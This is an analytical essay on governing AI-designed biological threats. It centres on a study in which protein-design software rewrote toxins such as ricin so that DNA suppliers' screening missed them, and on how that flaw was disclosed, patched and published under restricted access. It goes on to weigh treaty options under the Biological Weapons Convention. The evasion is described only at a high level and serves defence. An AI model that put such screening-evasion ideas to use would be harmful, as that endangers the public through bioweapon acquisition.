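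The older treaty cases also involved knowledge that nobody could take back. Governments responded to illegal CFC-11 and the Novichok nerve agents by acting on production, trade and inspection lists. For AI-designed proteins, the best-documented late response targeted DNA orders.

### The DNA-screening case

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop at the University of Washington. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wanted to know whether freely available protein-design software could rewrite a known toxin so that DNA suppliers would no longer recognise it. Suppliers screen orders with software that mostly looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences.

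Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, a company article, says researchers tested redesigned versions of the plant toxin ricin with two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The screening systems did not catch them. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, put the share that escaped at up to 100%. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on his own website, lists an internal report on the results dated 27 October 2023.

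Greg McKelvey, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, attended the workshop. He told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute the paper, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. The team then treated the discovery as software companies treat a new security flaw, which they keep confidential until they have a fix. It brought in DNA suppliers, developers of screening software, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Its rule of thumb was to include anyone who could have repeated the experiment within a few hours, since keeping the discovery secret from them would achieve little.

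#### Detection before and after the fix

For the full study, the team generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening tools, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The tools recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. The security specialist Schneier (2025) writes in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* that three of the four developers then updated their software. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the updates the tools caught on average 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to keep their function.

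The tools still missed the other 3%. The 97% figure also leaves out designs predicted to be unlikely to work, which the tools generally did not flag. If some of those predictions were wrong, the real gap is larger. It could also be smaller, because the team made no proteins and could not say whether any variant was toxic.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025), Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested AI redesigns of harmless proteins in the laboratory. They found that a design could have the right predicted shape without keeping the original's activity. They concluded that current design software could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both still worked and evaded screening. Testing the designs also took considerable time, skill and money.

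The fix has held so far. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the four updated tools still caught the redesigned proteins if a buyer ordered the DNA in short pieces. Two did so reliably without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but alternative versions of both did better. However, the test used only designs that at least three of the four tools had already caught whole, so it left out most of those that had escaped. The researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design software improves. Tools that predict what a sequence does, regardless of what it resembles, are not ready for use.

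| Date | Event | Months since the first tests |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | First tests and internal report | 0 |
| Probably the second half of 2024 | Ten months of confidential work end with patches for suppliers | 10 to 12 |
| By June 2025 | The laboratory follow-up publicly describes the flaw and its repair | 20 |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the main study | 24 |
| 13 July 2026 | The team publishes the test on short pieces | 33 |

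#### How the team published

The repair seems to have taken less than half of the two years before the paper appeared in *Science*. The team also had to decide how much to reveal. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that some of the people the team consulted urged full openness so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, and some wanted restraint. *Science* rejected the first version because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study.

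The solution was to publish the findings and restrict access to the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want the data or code apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, and state their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and can hand the archive to another organisation if it has to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely. The company believes no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

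### What a treaty body could have added

Microsoft's accounts of the project do not mention the Biological Weapons Convention, and the treaty probably could not have helped with the repair. The 2022 review conference ended ten months before the first tests, and the next is due in 2027. A yearly report would have been a poor place to disclose an unfixed flaw, because a warning to all 189 members would have reached any that had a secret weapons programme.

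After the repair, a treaty body could have reached countries and companies outside the group. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the patch went to DNA suppliers globally, but doesn't give the number of companies or countries. The 13 people who wrote the 2026 follow-up all work for organisations in the United States, Britain and Switzerland. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a much wider market, with a global network of suppliers that serves universities, companies and community laboratories.

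Some suppliers may not screen orders. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) reported that no country legally required it. Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. Most BWC members are not covered by these measures. A treaty report could have warned all members that older versions of the screening software were unreliable, and asked each government to confirm by a fixed date that suppliers on its territory had updated. Members with experience of screening could then have helped the others, perhaps through the cooperation mechanism that the Working Group is negotiating alongside the scientific one.

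A treaty body might also have made the findings easier to trust. At present, a government that doubts them has to request access to the data from a non-profit that receives money from an American company. Experts appointed by the treaty's members could check the evidence for governments that would never request access.

None of this would reach people who make their own DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the user's laboratory, can bypass suppliers' checks on sequences and customers. The review recommends building tamper-resistant screening into the machines and updating the software regularly. A treaty body could encourage governments to require this of manufacturers, and the requirement would have more effect if it came before many laboratories had bought machines without screening.

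### What the BWC can still do late

#### Recording a shared understanding

A review conference can declare that the treaty's ban covers a new technique. In the *Final Document* of the fourth Biological Weapons Convention review conference (1996), members noted apprehensions about microbiology, biotechnology, molecular biology, genetic engineering and "any applications resulting from genome studies", and reaffirmed that the ban in Article I applied to all such developments. AI models that design virus genomes learned from sequenced genomes, so that wording arguably covers their designs, though members agreed to it nearly three decades before researchers reported the first AI-designed virus genome.

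The 1996 conference's wording has aged well, probably because it named fields of science rather than products. Members also lose little by reaching an understanding late, because they would be interpreting a ban that has been in force since 1975.

Although the ban is broad, Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons. The members reaffirmed in a declaration at the same conference that use for hostile purposes was "effectively a violation of Article I", which left less room for a government to argue otherwise.

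Open-weight models raise a similar question. In 1996 members affirmed that Article III, which bans helping others to acquire biological weapons, covers any recipient, including groups within a country. They also said that members should not use it to restrict transfers of scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes. These statements neither clearly ban nor clearly protect publishing the weights of a model that can design both medicines and pathogens. Members could agree on what a government should check before it funds or permits such a release, but they would need consensus, and in 2022 they could not agree on a declaration.

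#### Guiding help under Article VII

Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention commits members to help a country if the Security Council decides that a violation of the treaty has exposed that country to danger. The 1996 review conference noted that members could provide emergency assistance while the Council was still deciding, and that the World Health Organization could help coordinate it. No member had invoked the article by then.

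A late review could make this help more useful. AI-designed variants of a known agent might evade current diagnostic tests, so a country that received standard test kits could wrongly conclude that the agent was absent. A review panel could advise which laboratories should be able to sequence an unfamiliar agent and how quickly they could produce a new test. This advice would be useful even if the panel did not know which model an attacker had used, and members could act on it at any time before an attack.

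#### Directing national controls

Article IV leaves enforcement to each government, so a review can only make recommendations. It can still point governments to controls that a new development has weakened, such as screening rules that cover too few suppliers. It could also recommend record-keeping. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks the United States to require suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed.

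Governments can also act on laboratories directly. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises a 2026 US policy under which officials and research institutions must assess the riskiest biological research before it receives federal money. The policy considers an experiment's possible consequences and doesn't rely on a limited list of pathogens, so it should adapt better to designed organisms. But because it depends on federal funding, it would not reach someone working secretly with a downloaded model.

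### Effects on the next release

No treaty body has reviewed an individual open biological model, so there is no direct evidence that such a review would change a later release. The nearest evidence comes from researchers and developers.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, the developers of the Evo and ESM models left data such as the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of training, and performance on dangerous tasks dropped sharply. They did this on their own initiative, before any official assessment. Researchers then showed that further training could restore some of what Evo 2 lacked. In *Science*, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed restricting access to the most dangerous data, about 1% of all biological data. This would limit what developers of later models could train on, but no government appears to have adopted the proposal.

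The evidence is better on the release of research data. Nine months after the *Science* paper, the 2026 follow-up used the same IBBIS system for its sensitive data. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues also withheld their filtered virus data and model weights, though not necessarily because of the earlier case.

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose extending this approach to the models themselves. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post comparing their plan with the one for data, explains that access would depend on each tool's risk. Staged access would also help reviewers by creating warning time where there is none now. By the earlier formula, if a university gave only vetted users access to a risky new model for the first 12 months, a yearly report that took six months to write would have an even chance of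 arriving before the open release. A two-month brief would arrive with most of the 12 months left.

Hosting sites could ask for a risk assessment before they list a model trained on pathogen data. A developer could still publish elsewhere, but most users would probably look on the main sites first. A review panel that had studied a harmful release could tell the sites which kinds of model need an assessment.

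These controls could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same blogger, examines how the proposed restrictions would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Any panel that recommends restrictions would need to say who can lift them in an emergency, and how fast.

### Objections to late review

#### Design will outrun detection

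Schneier expects AI's ability to create dangerous things to improve faster than its ability to detect their components. If he is right, each repair like the one in 2024 will stay effective for less time than the last. The researchers who made that repair partly agree, since they expect the present kind of screening to become less effective.

But *Beyond sequence similarity* describes checks on customers as an independent safeguard, though not a substitute for checking sequences, and these don't get weaker when a protein is harder to recognise. The repair also kept working against widely used design software from 2024 to at least July 2026, while new general models kept coming out. Even a temporary fix is worth having if nobody has yet exploited the flaw. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the companies in the project, told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to order malicious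 proteins.

The objection is much stronger against one-time reviews. Screening tools need repeated testing against new design software, and five years between tests would be far too long. Companies and specialist groups can test more often than a treaty body can. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe in a workshop paper how the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, founded in 2024, now coordinates responses to flaws in screening tools. Its members have already had to respond to a second study of this kind. A treaty panel could rely on the consortium for testing and concentrate on whether governments had acted on the results.

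#### An official assessment may advertise the hazard

A report from a treaty body would be easy to find and would carry authority. Even if every fact in it were already public, someone with bad intentions might learn from it which published methods experts consider most dangerous. The DNA-screening team kept its first results confidential because of this risk, and it restricted its data even after the repair.

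How much harm an assessment does depends on what people already know and whether a fix exists. If the weights and the paper are public and suppliers have a patch, attackers learn little from an official warning, while suppliers that haven't installed the patch may learn about it for the first time. If there is no fix, publicity mostly helps attackers, and the right course is to tell only the few organisations that can make one. A treaty panel should therefore probably stay out of cases where there is no fix, or pass what it knows to a body like the consortium. The BWC's proposed Review Group would be bad at keeping such information secret because it would have a place for an expert from every member.

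*Science* turned down a paper for being too vague, and sceptical governments might likewise reject a treaty panel's warning if they couldn't see the evidence. The best compromise so far is to publish the conclusions and let vetted experts examine the evidence. Countries with few such experts would still have to take the conclusions on trust.

Even after a repair is available, a public list of suppliers that have not updated their software, or of countries that do not require screening, would guide a malicious buyer to them. The panel could send each government its own result and publish only totals.

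#### Governments may treat the report as the action

A government under pressure to respond to a new AI model could point to a review and do nothing more. This is plausible given past reviews. The chemical weapons treaty's advisers recommended watching AI in 2018 and again in 2023. In 1996, BWC members repeated an earlier call for every country to pass the necessary laws, because some still had not.

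Those governments might have done nothing even without the report, though, so it did harm only where it replaced something better. A panel can reduce this risk by recommending actions whose completion others can check, for example by counting the suppliers in a country that screen orders. In the CFC-11 case, the request for an investigation specified who had to report and by what date. A recommendation to "continue to monitor developments" specifies neither and is easy to comply with.

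### How far a few cases can be generalised

The DNA-screening case is one success, and conditions were unusually favourable. A friendly team found the flaw before any known attacker did. The few software developers who could repair it were willing to work together, and suppliers could install the software fix without new buildings or laws. A friendly team might also be the first to find a flaw in the world's stock of vaccines or diagnostic tests, but the other advantages would be missing.

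Most of the detailed accounts come from Microsoft and its partners, who have reason to present the project well. Publication also favours successes, because a team that found a flaw and failed to fix it would have good reason not to announce it. Outside experts were generally positive but cautious. One, commenting for the Science Media Centre, a British service that collects scientists' reactions for journalists, welcomed the early discovery and called for continued attention.

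The case shows how many designs the software catches. Nobody could measure how many attacks it prevented, because there were almost no malicious orders. The case also provides no direct evidence about treaties, since no treaty body took part. Treaty bodies did take part in the CFC-11 and nerve-agent cases, but those concerned chemicals that inspectors can look for, and public exposure may explain the CFC-11 response better than expert advice does. Together, the cases are reasonable evidence that people can still reduce a hazard after it becomes public if the fix lies with a few identifiable organisations, but weak evidence that a treaty review would prompt them to act.
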